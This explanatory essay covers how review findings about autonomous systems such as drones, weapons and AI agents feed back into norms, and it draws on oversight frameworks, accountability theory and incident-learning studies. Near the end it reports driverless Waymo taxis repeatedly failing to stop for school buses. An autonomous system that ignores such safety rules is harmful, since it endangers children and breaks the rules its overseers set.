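# From accountability review back to norm-setting: how findings about autonomous systems change the rules for the next deployment

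## The three stages of overseeing an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal people have set. Examples include a drone that plots its own route to a destination people have chosen, a driverless car, and an AI agent that works through a task on a computer. This independence makes such systems useful but also hard to supervise, because the people who answer for a system did not choose the particular actions it took.

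*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system, and intervene when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. People also have to set standards beforehand and review what happened afterwards, so oversight can be divided into three stages. In the interpretation stage, before deployment, people decide what behaviour is acceptable by turning broad aims into rules and rules into tests. In the observation stage, during deployment, they check the system's behaviour against those tests. In the review stage, after deployment, a body with the authority to judge examines what happened, identifies what went wrong and holds someone to account for it.

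A review produces findings, which are conclusions about what happened and why. When findings change the aims, rules or tests before the next deployment, the stages form a loop. The route from findings to these changes is the feedback link, and it is often missing.

### From values to requirements

The three-stage model grew out of research in Sweden and the Netherlands between 2019 and 2024. Its interpretation and observation stages come from the Glass Box approach, which four computer scientists at Umeå University proposed. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) criticised the many statements of AI ethics principles that governments and organisations had published, because they often lacked a precise account of what a principle such as fairness would mean inside a working system. The Glass Box approach requires people to write that account down.

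Norm-setting works on three levels. A value is a broad aim, such as safety. A norm is a rule that serves the value, such as "stay out of restricted airspace". A requirement is a testable specification, such as a list of coordinates that a drone may not enter. There may be several layers of norms between the value and the requirements, each more concrete than the one above it.

The levels are linked by a relation that philosophers and logicians call "counts as". It takes the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is meeting a concrete norm and Y is meeting a more abstract one. Meeting a given norm may therefore count as respecting privacy in one country or line of business but not in another. A second relation runs upwards from each requirement to the norm or value it serves. A designer can read down the hierarchy to learn what to build, and an auditor who finds a broken requirement can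 read up it to learn which value is at stake.

Aler Tubella and colleagues work through the case of a bank that uses an AI system to decide on mortgages. They find at least three ways to understand the value of fairness here: between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, and over time, so that the bank does not change its policy without warning. Each interpretation leads to different norms. Fairness to the customer might require the bank to grant a loan whenever the monthly payments come to less than 30% of expected income. Fairness between customers might require it to give the same decision to any two people in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000.

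The researchers do not defend these figures, and readers are free to reject them. They argue that each figure is based on a stated understanding of fairness, so a critic knows exactly what to dispute. Choices that seem technical matter a good deal. For example, if "income" means a customer's expected income over the next ten years rather than just the next year, the norm favours people with permanent jobs over those on temporary contracts.

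Values can also conflict. A couple may qualify for a loan today while expecting a child and planning to work part-time, which would cut their income by 25%. Fairness to the bank suggests that they should disclose the plan, though they may be entitled to keep it private. One possible norm is that customers tell the bank exactly what they already tell the tax agency. As a requirement, this norm limits the data that anyone may enter into the system.

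### Checking a system from the outside

In the observation stage, observers treat the system as a black box. They record its inputs and outputs and compare both with the requirements, without any knowledge of its internal workings. They work this way because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people who run a system may lack the training to understand its code even if they could see it. Checking from the outside also lets an auditor apply the same test to two systems with entirely different designs.

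Not every norm suits such a check. Aler Tubella and colleagues ask that observers be able to verify a norm at any moment, using little of their available time and resources. A bank could train a neural network on its past decisions to treat similar applicants alike. Monitoring whether the network's decisions ever differ from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage is much harder, because it takes data on many applicants and a definition of "similar".

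The box can also be too tight or too loose. If the bank may never charge more than one and a half times the central bank's interest rate, its ceiling is 6% when the central bank's rate is 4%. When that rate falls to zero, so does the ceiling, and the bank can no longer lend at a profit. Fixing the mortgage rate at two points above the central bank's rate would still let it lend at a profit, but the researchers suspect that this rule is too loose to guarantee much fairness. This matters after deployment because a requirement that was sensible when people wrote it can fail later without any fault in the system.

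Once the observations are collected, the result follows logically. Each requirement is evaluated as true or false, these results determine which norms the system has met, and the norms determine which values it has respected in that context. But a system can pass every test and still violate a value if the people who wrote the norms misjudged what that value demanded.

### Nine blocks, and the missing stage

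The Glass Box approach covers the time before and during deployment. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, adds the period after deployment. Its framework is a grid of nine blocks, with three layers of control for each of the three phases of a deployment.

The technical layer contains the machine, including its input, internal corrections and output. The socio-technical layer contains the people who operate it, together with their instructions, skills and ability to explain afterwards what happened. The governance layer contains the institutions that supervise those people. The layers depend on one another. For example, without a proper record of the machine's output, an operator has little to explain and an institution has little to review.

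Verdiesen filled in the grid twice, once from the academic literature and once from the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use to control weapons. The literature contained no process by which an institution oversees a system in use, so the governance block during deployment stayed empty. For the armed forces, that block contains the targeting process, a planning cycle that links a campaign's objectives to particular attacks. But the military runs this process itself, and no independent institution monitors it.

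Autonomy creates another gap, in the socio-technical block during deployment. The operator of a fully autonomous weapon specifies its goal but not the actions it will take to reach it, and so has no control over those actions after launch. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) proposes the Glass Box approach to fill both gaps and maps its two stages onto the grid.

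The two stages of the Glass Box approach, interpretation and observation, closely fit the framework's first two columns. Interpretation covers the column before deployment, with values in the governance layer, norms in the socio-technical layer and requirements in the technical layer. Observation covers the column during deployment, where an institution monitors the system in the governance layer, a check verifies its behaviour in the technical layer, and the socio-technical layer between them remains a black box. Observation ends with either confirmation that the system met its specifications or evidence of a violation, but nobody has to explain a violation just because there is evidence of it. Verdiesen and colleagues therefore added a review stage for the column after deployment, with a forum in the governance layer, the actor who answers to it in the socio-technical layer, and the conduct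 under review in the technical layer. The outcome of the review should then feed back into interpretation before the next deployment. *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022) listed this last step as future work.

| Block | Layer and phase | Control in the literature | Dutch military instrument | Place in the three stages |
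|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governance, before | Supervision in advance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Values |
| 2 | Governance, during | None found | Targeting process | Monitoring |
| 3 | Governance, after | Review | Evaluation for parliament | Forum |
| 4 | Socio-technical, before | Control measures set in advance | Rules of engagement | Norms |
| 5 | Socio-technical, during | Ongoing control | Forward air controller, who directs the release of a weapon | Black box |
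| 6 | Socio-technical, after | Account of what happened | After-action report | Actor |
| 7 | Technical, before | Input | Weapon control status, which fixes the level of control over a weapon | Requirements |
| 8 | Technical, during | Feedback mechanism | Guidance of some missiles | Verification |
| 9 | Technical, after | Output | Battle damage assessment | Conduct |

The "feedback mechanism" in block 8 is feedback in the engineering sense, in which a machine compares its position with its goal and corrects the difference, as a guided missile does in flight. It is easy to confuse with the feedback link, but while it can keep one missile on course, it cannot change the rule about where missiles may go.

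The Glass Box approach also contains a shorter loop. Verdiesen and colleagues note that continuous observation shows which requirements a system consistently fails, and that this may prompt people to change either the system or the requirements. This loop needs no forum or formal review, but it gives nobody outside the deploying organisation a say in what changes, and nobody has to justify leaving things as they are.

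The division into before, during and after suits a military mission, which has a launch and a landing, better than it suits a hospital's diagnostic software or a driverless taxi service, which may run for years without an obvious "after". Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by task. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight uses data from days or weeks of operation to retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. All three can happen while the system is in service. For such systems, the review stage is best understood as beginning after an incident or a set period, and the "next deployment" as the next version of the software or the next renewal of permission to operate.

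### What it means to hold someone to account

The review stage is based on a definition from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers. The actor may face consequences as a result. People often use "accountable" more loosely, as praise roughly equivalent to "fair" or "open". Bovens wanted a narrower definition so that a researcher could establish whether a given official or agency was accountable at all.

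An actor can be an official or an organisation. A forum can be one person, such as a minister, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must feel obliged to appear before that particular forum. Publishing information for anyone to read is transparency, which may give a forum the material it needs but does not oblige anyone to face its questions. A drone manufacturer that posted all its flight logs online would be transparent but not yet accountable in this sense.

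Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from a non-committal exchange of information. The word "consequences" is deliberately milder than "sanctions", since in many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress effectively, and a forum may also approve of what it hears.

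The consequences need not come from the forum itself. Audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who then has to press the head of the agency. A recommendation, meaning a change that reviewers ask a named body to make because of a finding, may have to go through several bodies or officials before anyone acts on it.

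Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum, and Verdiesen considers what each would look like for autonomous weapons:

- Political forums consist of elected politicians. A parliament might hold a formal investigation into a defence minister's conduct.
- Legal forums are courts. For weapons this could mean a criminal court or a trial for war crimes.
- Administrative forums, such as audit offices and ombudsmen, scrutinise organisations from the outside without being courts. A third-party auditing committee could take this role.
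- Professional forums enforce the codes and practices of an occupation, as a supervisory body within a defence ministry might.
- Social forums consist of interest groups, non-governmental organisations and the public, to whom public bodies feel they owe an explanation.

Verdiesen leaves social forums out of the framework for weapons, because the process is not formal and offers no possibility of judgement and sanctions.

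Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but Verdiesen and colleagues point out that people also use it to prevent harm, by reproducing, internalising and adjusting norms. This is why the review stage can form part of a loop. A forum that only assigned blame would complete the third column of the grid without changing the first.

### A surveillance drone, from planning to debrief

To show that people could put the model into practice, Verdiesen and colleagues applied it to a military drone that flies by itself over an area to gather intelligence. The drone is unarmed because, Verdiesen explains, not all the researchers involved were comfortable working on a scenario with an autonomous weapon.

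The drone must follow three norms. It must stay within its area of operation, not cross a restricted operating zone, and avoid any electronic-warfare threat, meaning an area where an opponent could disrupt its electronics. These norms come from existing rules of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, such as the rules of engagement, and were not derived from values, so the example begins halfway down the hierarchy.

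The norms become requirements for the flight path. The drone must be able to plot waypoints by GPS, for instance, and the observers need the coordinates of all three areas. If *P* is the set of positions that the drone records, *A* the area of operation, *R* the restricted zone and *E* the area under electronic threat, the tests are:

- *P* lies entirely within *A*.
- *P* and *R* have no point in common.
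- *P* and *E* have no point in common.

A flight complies only if it passes all the tests. Even these simple tests depend on details such as how often the drone records its position, since a brief crossing could fall between two recorded points.

The researchers modelled the procedure around the flight as a Coloured Petri Net, a kind of diagram in which tokens move from one state to the next as events occur. Planners first check the map and the weather. If there is no map, they request one, and if the weather is bad, they replan the mission. They then check the area of operation, the restricted zone and the electronic threat, and request any boundary they do not know. The model only then calculates a flight path and sends the mission for approval. If the approver refuses, the planners must resolve the reason before they continue. Once the mission is approved, they request a drone and the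 mission begins.

Nobody checks the drone during the flight. The researchers assume that it has no contact with its operator because communications have failed, an opponent is interfering or the operator is unprepared. The grid places observation during deployment, but in this example it happens after the landing. An observer can then establish that the drone entered the restricted zone, but it is too late to turn it around.

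After the drone lands, a person manually checks the flight against the three norms and, separately, against the planned path. Keeping the checks separate makes sense because a drone may leave its planned path without breaking any norm, or, if the planners used an outdated map, follow the path perfectly and still cross the restricted zone. The person records the results of both checks, good and bad, in a debrief report, including a violation if the drone crossed the zone. Comparing coordinates cannot show why the drone crossed it.

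The debrief report leads into the review stage, which is the weakest part of the example. Verdiesen identifies the flight path as the conduct under review, the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. This fits poorly with the definition that the review stage is supposed to apply, because a drone cannot feel obliged to explain itself and has nothing to fear from a negative judgement. The operator, the mission planner or the unit that approved the flight would each be a more plausible actor. A debrief could perhaps serve as a professional forum, but only if someone present had the authority to question those people and act on their answers, and nobody in the example has that role.

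Verdiesen calls the exercise a toy example and suggests that drone experts should still check whether the modelled steps match a real mission. The planning procedure ends when the drone returns to the pool, ready for another mission, and the evaluation ends with a draft of the debrief report. Verdiesen and colleagues write that people can use the violations recorded in the report as lessons for the next mission and to update the norms. But the procedure has no step for rewriting the norms, so the same drone could take off again under the same three norms while the report is still a draft.

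## Why findings often fail to reach the people who set the norms

The surveillance drone is a toy example and cannot establish that real oversight lacks a feedback link. The case for thinking that it does is an argument in four steps:

1. People write norms before deployment, so the norms are partly guesses about the setting in which the system will work.
2. A review after deployment shows where the guesses were wrong.
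3. The body that reviews usually cannot change the norms, and the body that can change them does not have to listen.
4. Failures that somebody has already identified therefore happen again.

The evidence for these steps varies a good deal in quality, and much of it comes from hospitals and industrial firms rather than autonomous systems.

### Norms as guesses, reviews as tests

Norms depend on context, so people have to update them whenever the setting or the deploying organisation changes. Verdiesen notes that some, such as an organisation's standing rules, may apply to any deployment. Some norms are also better founded than the word "guess" suggests. A ban on flying near airports, for example, rests on long experience, and one more flight is unlikely to change it. "Guess" fits better when a system is new or is used in a setting where nobody has used it before.

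A review may not show where the guesses failed. Verdiesen defines the relevant feedback as information on whether the system complied with the criteria people set before deployment. By this definition, a drone that follows a bad norm may produce no finding. For example, if planners draw a restricted zone too small, the drone can stay outside it and still film a hospital courtyard, and the mistake comes to light only if somebody complains.

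Reviewers also depend on what others chose to record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, point out that the people who design and run automated systems often do not think to document the organisational choices around them. Incomplete records can lead reviewers to look for the problem in the wrong place. If a log contains the drone's positions but not the name of the person who approved an outdated map, reviewers may well blame the navigation software. Recording everything does not solve this, because too much information can hide what a forum needs.

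Even a sound finding may not lead to a usable recommendation. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* (2020) compares accident reports with the records of failed engineering projects. Most of the accident reports did not explicitly link their recommendations to particular findings, and some made only a few recommendations, often covering only some of the findings. The report on the Bhopal accident, a deadly gas leak at an Indian pesticide plant in 1984, made no recommendations. A norm-setter reading such a report learns that something went wrong but has to work out alone which rule to change.

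### What a review is for

Part of the explanation is that many reviews have another purpose. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, identify three reasons for holding public bodies to account:

- **Democratic control.** Voters delegate power to a parliament, which delegates to ministers, who delegate to ministries and agencies. Accountability lets those higher up this chain check that those below are doing what they want.
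- **Limits on power.** Courts and audit offices prevent or expose abuse. For this they need powers of investigation and sanctions strong enough to deter.
- **Learning.** Officials receive feedback on their own performance and use it to do better.

A review designed for democratic control or for limiting power may be of little use to a norm-setter because it takes the standard as given. The forum asks whether officials followed the wishes of elected politicians or obeyed the law. For example, a court has finished its work once it finds that a drone operator followed the rules of engagement, even if those rules caused the harm. In a review designed for learning, the forum also has to ask whether the standard was good. Bovens and colleagues want such a review to give officials a reason to reconsider the values and assumptions behind their policies.

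The purposes also call for different settings. Limiting power requires a forum that people fear, but learning requires them to feel safe enough to admit mistakes. Bovens and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a field study of eight boards that oversee Dutch government agencies operating at arm's length from their ministries. The minister appoints each board, which meets the agency's managers about once every two months. The board is formally meant to serve all three purposes, but the discussions were mostly about future plans rather than past performance, and both sides valued the board's advice more than its scrutiny. When an agency came into conflict with its minister, the board tended to side with the agency.

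Bovens and colleagues conclude that the boards come closest to supporting learning. The managers took their board's advice seriously, but the board also shielded them from the minister, who sits above the agency in the chain of delegation. Such a forum may improve how an agency works within its instructions while making it less likely that anyone reconsiders those instructions.

A review can serve more than one purpose. Other organisations can learn from a public review what people expect of them, even if the forum set out only to judge one organisation. But this is a by-product, and the review is not designed to ensure it.

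### How far findings travel in the Dutch armed forces

Verdiesen's main evidence that reviewers and norm-setters are separate comes from the Dutch military instruments in the nine-block grid. Each time the Dutch armed forces use a weapon, they file an after-action report, which the military police pass on to the Public Prosecution Office. The report draws on a battle damage assessment, which estimates what the attack hit and destroyed. After the mission ends, the government evaluates it for parliament and publishes the evaluation online, including the rules of engagement and the number of times the forces used their weapons. The government sometimes orders a second review five years later.

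Some of these findings do change norms. The armed forces can respond to after-action reports by adjusting the rules of engagement, which govern when and how troops may use force. According to Verdiesen, such changes are more common than changes at the top of the hierarchy because the military controls both the reports and the rules.

The top-level document is the mission mandate, in which the UN or NATO sets out a mission's tasks. Verdiesen writes that findings from the post-mission review often do not feed back into the mandate. The likely reason is that a national institution is responsible for the review and a multilateral one for the mandate, which makes it hard to fit one country's lessons into the mandate. The Dutch parliament, for example, can question a Dutch minister about a mission but cannot amend a NATO mandate.

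This evidence is thin. Verdiesen worked for the Royal Netherlands Army while writing the dissertation and may know the practice firsthand, but does not count the missions in which the link failed or describe a particular finding that got lost. Verdiesen says only that the division between institutions "might be" the reason. The evidence covers one country and conventional weapons, and it rests on one author's mapping of instruments onto a framework that, as Verdiesen acknowledges, still needs formal validation.

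The break matters less for findings about the use of weapons, because the mandate contains no details about it. If a review found that a drone recorded its position too rarely to detect a brief border crossing, the armed forces could change the technical requirements without asking the UN. The break matters more for findings about a mission's aims, for instance that troops could not carry out the mandate's tasks without endangering civilians. The Dutch case therefore supports a narrower claim than the general argument: findings can change the norms that the reviewed organisation controls, but they do not easily reach the people who set the norms above it.

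### Where organisations lose lessons

ESREDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines for industries with major accident hazards, distinguishes learning within an organisation, learning across organisations and learning by society, which includes changes to regulations and standards. Studies of safety management suggest that many lessons are lost within a single organisation, without leading to change there or reaching other institutions.

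*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides the learning process into eleven steps, grouped into four stages, from reporting an incident to evaluating the changes that followed. The researchers sent a survey to about 2,200 members of the Dutch society of safety professionals and to personal contacts in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction, transport and government. They analysed 303 complete responses from those sectors. Respondents stated whether their organisation had a formal arrangement for each step and how well the step worked in practice.

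| Stage | Formally organised | Performed well | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and analysing | 85% | 65% | 65% |
| Planning interventions | 70% | 60% | 39% |
| Intervening | 59% | 51% | 20% |
| Evaluating | 53% | 38% | 8% |

The last column comes from multiplying the shares in the column before it. Drupsteen and colleagues argue that each stage depends on the one before, so an organisation cannot plan a good remedy for an accident it has not analysed. They conclude that organisations use less than 10% of their "learning potential".

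The percentages are shares of respondents who thought that a stage went well, not shares of lessons that got through it. Multiplying them assumes that doing well at one stage is unrelated to doing well at the next. If the organisations that evaluate well also investigate, plan and intervene well, as many as 38% could be performing well throughout, but if there is little overlap, the true figure could be close to zero. The decline from each stage to the next is better supported than the multiplied figure, although it too reflects the opinions of safety professionals, who often carry out the investigations themselves.

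When asked for the worst bottleneck, 20% of respondents chose evaluation and 19% chose incident reporting. Case studies of three large companies found similar problems. Planned actions got lost among the many others that came out of incident analyses and audits, and companies tended to make quick fixes and leave the more complex underlying causes alone. The researchers found no case in which a company had checked whether a remedy prevented further incidents. A company that skips this check may never learn whether a norm it revised after an accident is better than the old one.

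*Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2014) followed individual recommendations from 55 incident investigations completed at a Swedish university hospital between 2008 and 2010. In 2012 the researchers interviewed the managers who had ordered the investigations, or their successors, about 254 of the 289 recommendations. The hospital had acted on 45% and had not acted on 33%. Nobody could tell whether it had acted on the other 22%, because it had no proper system for recording what it did with recommendations.

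The results also offer some evidence on whether organisational boundaries stop findings from being acted on. The hospital had acted on 82 of the 175 recommendations (47%) that a department could carry out by itself, and on 30 of the 72 (42%) that needed the cooperation of another department or the hospital's management. It had acted on one of the seven that required somebody outside the hospital, such as a public authority or a drug company.

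Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that recommendations succeed when they are "close in space", meaning close to the department that has to act. Their data offer only modest support for this. Success rates differ little between recommendations to a single department and those to the hospital as a whole, and the seven addressed to outside bodies are too few to give a reliable rate. The small number of recommendations to outside bodies may be more telling. They made up less than 3% of the total, which the researchers attribute partly to a method of investigation that traces a chain of causes and tends to end at local ones. Findings may therefore fail to reach the people who set the wider norms because investigators rarely address recommendations to them.

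Staff turnover also meant that, over time, fewer managers knew about the findings. By the time of the interviews, the hospital had replaced its chief medical officer, who had been involved in 29 of the investigations. The successor had looked at three of them. New heads of department had looked at six out of 41. The length of an investigation, by contrast, seemed to make no difference to whether anyone acted on it, although some took 12 working hours and others 150.

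Other studies suggest why organisations put more effort into investigating than into making changes. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (2025), staff said that investigation had become an "industry", which left less time to apply its lessons. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025), based on the views of health staff in Australia and other countries, found that few people had to answer for whether a review led to change, which means an organisation can meet its obligation to investigate without improving anything.

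Direct evidence that known failures recur is harder to find. In *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), many interviewees said their organisation had already identified problems with staffing and training in earlier emergencies, including its response to Ebola. One manager recalled that the lesson about staff shortages emerged from every response "but was never really addressed". Others thought the organisation had learned and improved during the pandemic. These accounts are recollections. Staff shortages may also persist because nobody will pay for more staff. In that case, the right people already know about the problem but have put other priorities first, and a better route for findings would not fix it.

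### What the public record of AI incidents shows

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often there is visible evidence of oversight when an AI system goes wrong. They used the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and failures involving AI. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with the governance of a deployed system.

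They checked these incidents against nine provisions that apply after deployment. Two come from the EU's AI Act and two from its data protection law, the GDPR. The other five come from the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems already in use. They much more often found evidence that an organisation had recalled, suspended or removed the system (57.5%), usually after the harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Only 24 incidents (5%) came to light through an organisation's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest.

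The 77.1% is not a rate of lawbreaking, because the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and nobody could have violated it in 2020. Mumtaz and colleagues also coded the incidents by searching automatically for keywords in public reports and in the database's own fields. A company that monitored its system closely, but whose monitoring was never reported, would be coded the same way as one that did no monitoring. They also treat missing evidence inconsistently. Under the AI Act they count missing evidence of monitoring as non-compliance, but under the GDPR they classify 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence.

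The study's most striking comparison has a similar weakness. Organisations complied at least partly with the monitoring requirement in 87.5% of cases when they detected the incident themselves, compared with 5.3% when outsiders detected it. But the test for compliance included how the incident was detected. An organisation that catches a fault through its own monitoring has supplied evidence of monitoring, so some of the difference follows from the definition. The researchers also warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

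A lack of public evidence can show that outsiders had nothing to check. This is a real loss when the norm-setter is a regulator or standards body, because it cannot use monitoring data it has never seen to revise a rule. The company's own engineers may still have learned something. The study also did not examine whether any incident led to a changed rule, so it is better evidence about whether failures become findings than about what happens to findings afterwards.

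Internal records do not always show whether a finding led to change, either. *Workplace Violence Prevention in Forensic Psychiatric Nursing* (2026) examined five years of incident reports from a Finnish hospital. Managers had often noted the follow-up actions staff agreed on, but the reports did not show whether anyone had carried them out or whether they had worked.

### Learning that leaves no record

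The gap between findings and norms may be smaller than it looks, because much of the learning may happen out of public view. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies hesitate to keep written accounts of harm because opponents in a lawsuit could obtain them. Many companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and descriptions of flaws in their models, which serve some of the same functions. Engineers may therefore fix many faults that never appear in any review.

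The evidence from the Swedish hospital is firmer. Wrigstad and colleagues found that in 19 of 50 cases, the incident itself had prompted changes that the investigators had not recommended. One department started a recurring training course, which a manager described as completely independent of the investigation. The hospital therefore changed more after incidents than the 45% of recommendations it acted on would suggest.

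Informal learning is limited, however, by the memory and authority of the people who do it. New managers at the hospital seldom knew about old investigations even when a written report existed, and unwritten lessons are probably even easier to lose. A department can start a training course, but it cannot informally change a national regulation. Other organisations cannot copy a remedy they have never heard of. McGregor began work on the database in 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes, hoping that companies and governments would eventually share their records. Eight years later, McGregor writes that this has not happened in the way the database's founders had hoped.

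McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into new engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Because this feedback would stay inside the company, it could improve the company's next product without changing the norms of a regulator or any competitor.

### Reviews that only judge

Another objection is that some reviews should only judge conduct. A criminal court should decide whether the accused broke the law as it stood at the time, because it would be unfair to convict an operator under a norm that judges devised after the flight. There are also good reasons to keep judges from rewriting norms that elected politicians have made. Bovens and colleagues observe that judicial review of legislation can limit power while weakening democratic control, because it restricts what an elected legislature may decide.

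The same reasoning applies to the Dutch case. If one national parliament could rewrite a mandate that many states had agreed to, the other states would lose their say. The apparent defect in the feedback link may be a deliberate division of authority. A public hearing where victims can speak and officials have to explain themselves is also worth holding even if no norm changes.

This objection is a reason not to merge the reviewer with the norm-setter, and it leaves room for a norm-setter to have good grounds for rejecting a finding. But it is no reason for the norm-setter never to see the finding, or to see it and not respond. A court can rule only on guilt and still produce a judgment that could show a defence ministry that its rules of engagement were at fault. Whether the ministry learns this depends on whether someone there has the job of reading the judgment for that purpose.

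## Repairing a system, changing a requirement and changing a norm

An official who reads a court's judgment or a debrief report still has to decide what to change. A finding can take effect at four levels: the values, norms and requirements of the Glass Box approach and, below them, the system itself. The surveillance drone could produce a finding at each level:

- At the level of the system, the drone enters the restricted zone because its GPS receiver is faulty. Engineers replace the receiver and leave every written instruction as it was.
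- At the level of the requirement, the receiver works but the zone's coordinates come from an outdated map. Planners correct the coordinates. The norm is still "stay out of the restricted zone", but a different flight path now counts as obeying it.
- At the level of the norm, the drone stays outside a correctly drawn zone and still films a hospital courtyard. Somebody has to write a new rule, for example that the drone may not record within 200 metres of a hospital.
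- At the level of the value, an inquiry concludes that planners never considered the privacy of people on the ground. The ministry adds privacy to the aims that its norms must serve, which may lead to several new norms.

Asking which text has to be revised helps identify the level of a change. If no text has to be revised, the change is a repair. A change at a higher level also requires changes below it, since a rule about hospitals has no effect until somebody lists the hospitals' coordinates and loads them into the drone. A lower-level change doesn't require a higher one, so engineers could replace faulty receivers for years without anybody asking whether the drone should fly over the town.

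### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two American scholars of organisations, described a similar difference in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, people correct an error while keeping their existing policies and goals. In double-loop learning, they also question those policies and goals and may change them. Argyris illustrated single-loop learning with a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 68°F. Asking whether 68°F is the right setting, which only a person can do, would be double-loop learning. Argyris and Schön argued that organisations are much better at single-loop learning, partly because questioning a rule can embarrass the people who made it.

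Replacing a GPS receiver is clearly single-loop learning, and adopting a new rule about hospitals is double-loop. Changing a requirement is harder to classify, because people lower in the hierarchy follow it as a rule while those above them use it as a means to an end. The engineer who loads the drone's coordinates sees a correction to the map as a change in the rules, but the commander sees the drone following the same rule better. Whether learning is single-loop or double-loop therefore depends on whose rule is in question.

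A technical change can also alter a norm without anybody discussing it, as when the bank in the mortgage example redefines "income" and so changes who gets a loan. Conversely, a norm-setter may seriously question a rule after an incident and decide to keep it. This is double-loop learning in the sense that the rule was questioned, but a count of amended rules would not include it because the text stayed the same.

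### An average of 99%

In a second invented case in Verdiesen's dissertation, the drone carries missiles. It protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives, and it is allowed to attack people it identifies with 99% confidence as members of an opposing group. It detects three people aiming weapons at the soldiers from behind a rock about 300 metres away. The facial recognition software identifies all three as members of the group, and the drone attacks.

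The review after the mission finds that the software was 100% confident about two of the people and 97% confident about the third. The group passed because the average was 99%, even though one person's score fell short. An outside auditing committee traces the problem to the technical requirements, which specified an average for the group instead of a score for each person. Verdiesen treats this as a fault at the technical level. The supplier changes the requirement and modifies the system, and a committee that reviews weapons under international law assesses the modified system before it flies again.

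This diagnosis is right if, under the norm, each person already had to reach 99%, because the requirement was then a poor translation of the norm. But the case gives only the figure, and "99% confidence" can apply to a person or to a group.

Suppose the scores are true probabilities and the errors are independent. The chance that all three identifications are correct is 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.97 = 0.970. If the rule instead applies to each person and all three just pass it with 99%, the chance is 0.99³, which is also 0.970. Either way, the attack has about a 3% risk of hitting at least one person by mistake.

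The two rules differ in who bears this risk. The average lets the third person bear all of it, while the individual threshold limits each person's risk to 1%. The individual rule would have stopped this attack, or at least spared the third person, but it would allow another attack that is just as likely to include a mistake.

The difference grows with the size of the group. If everybody else scores 100%, the average allows one person's score to fall by one percentage point for each member of the group:

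| People in the group | Lowest score the average allows | Chance that all are correct if one person has that score and the rest have 100% | Chance that all are correct if everybody has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0.366 |

In a group of 100, applying the threshold to the average allows an attack on somebody the software rates as certainly not a member. Applying it to each individual rules this out, but still allows an attack with a 63% chance of at least one mistake. In both situations the expected number of mistaken identifications is one, whether or not the errors are independent, because it is the sum of each person's chance of being the wrong target.

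A ministry might find neither rule acceptable and instead limit the chance of any mistake in a single attack to 1%. Each person would then need a score of about 99.7% in an attack on three people, and about 99.99% in an attack on 100. To choose between these rules, somebody has to decide whether the aim is to protect each person from a high risk or to limit the harm from the attack as a whole. Testing the software cannot settle this, so the choice has to be made when the norm is set.

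Verdiesen's classification has a reasonable defence. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and this protection applies to each person separately. On this reading, the law already required the individual rule, and whoever specified the average made a mistake. But the protocol sets no threshold for doubt, so choosing 99% would still be a decision about a norm.

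The scores are also doubtful, because a facial recognition score usually measures how closely two images match, and turning it into a probability takes further assumptions. No such software is right every time it reports 100%. If a reviewer found that only 90% of people with a score of 99% were members of the group, the fault would lie in the system, and neither version of the rule would give the intended protection.

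The level of a change matters because it determines who takes part. Verdiesen recommends that feedback on autonomous weapons involve a wide range of people, including non-governmental organisations and citizens' groups, but the only stakeholders in the worked case are the defence ministry, the auditing committee and the supplier. Those three make sense for fixing a technical fault but seem too few for deciding how much risk of mistaken death one person may bear.

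### Driverless taxis and school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis operated in Austin by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, repeatedly failed to do so.

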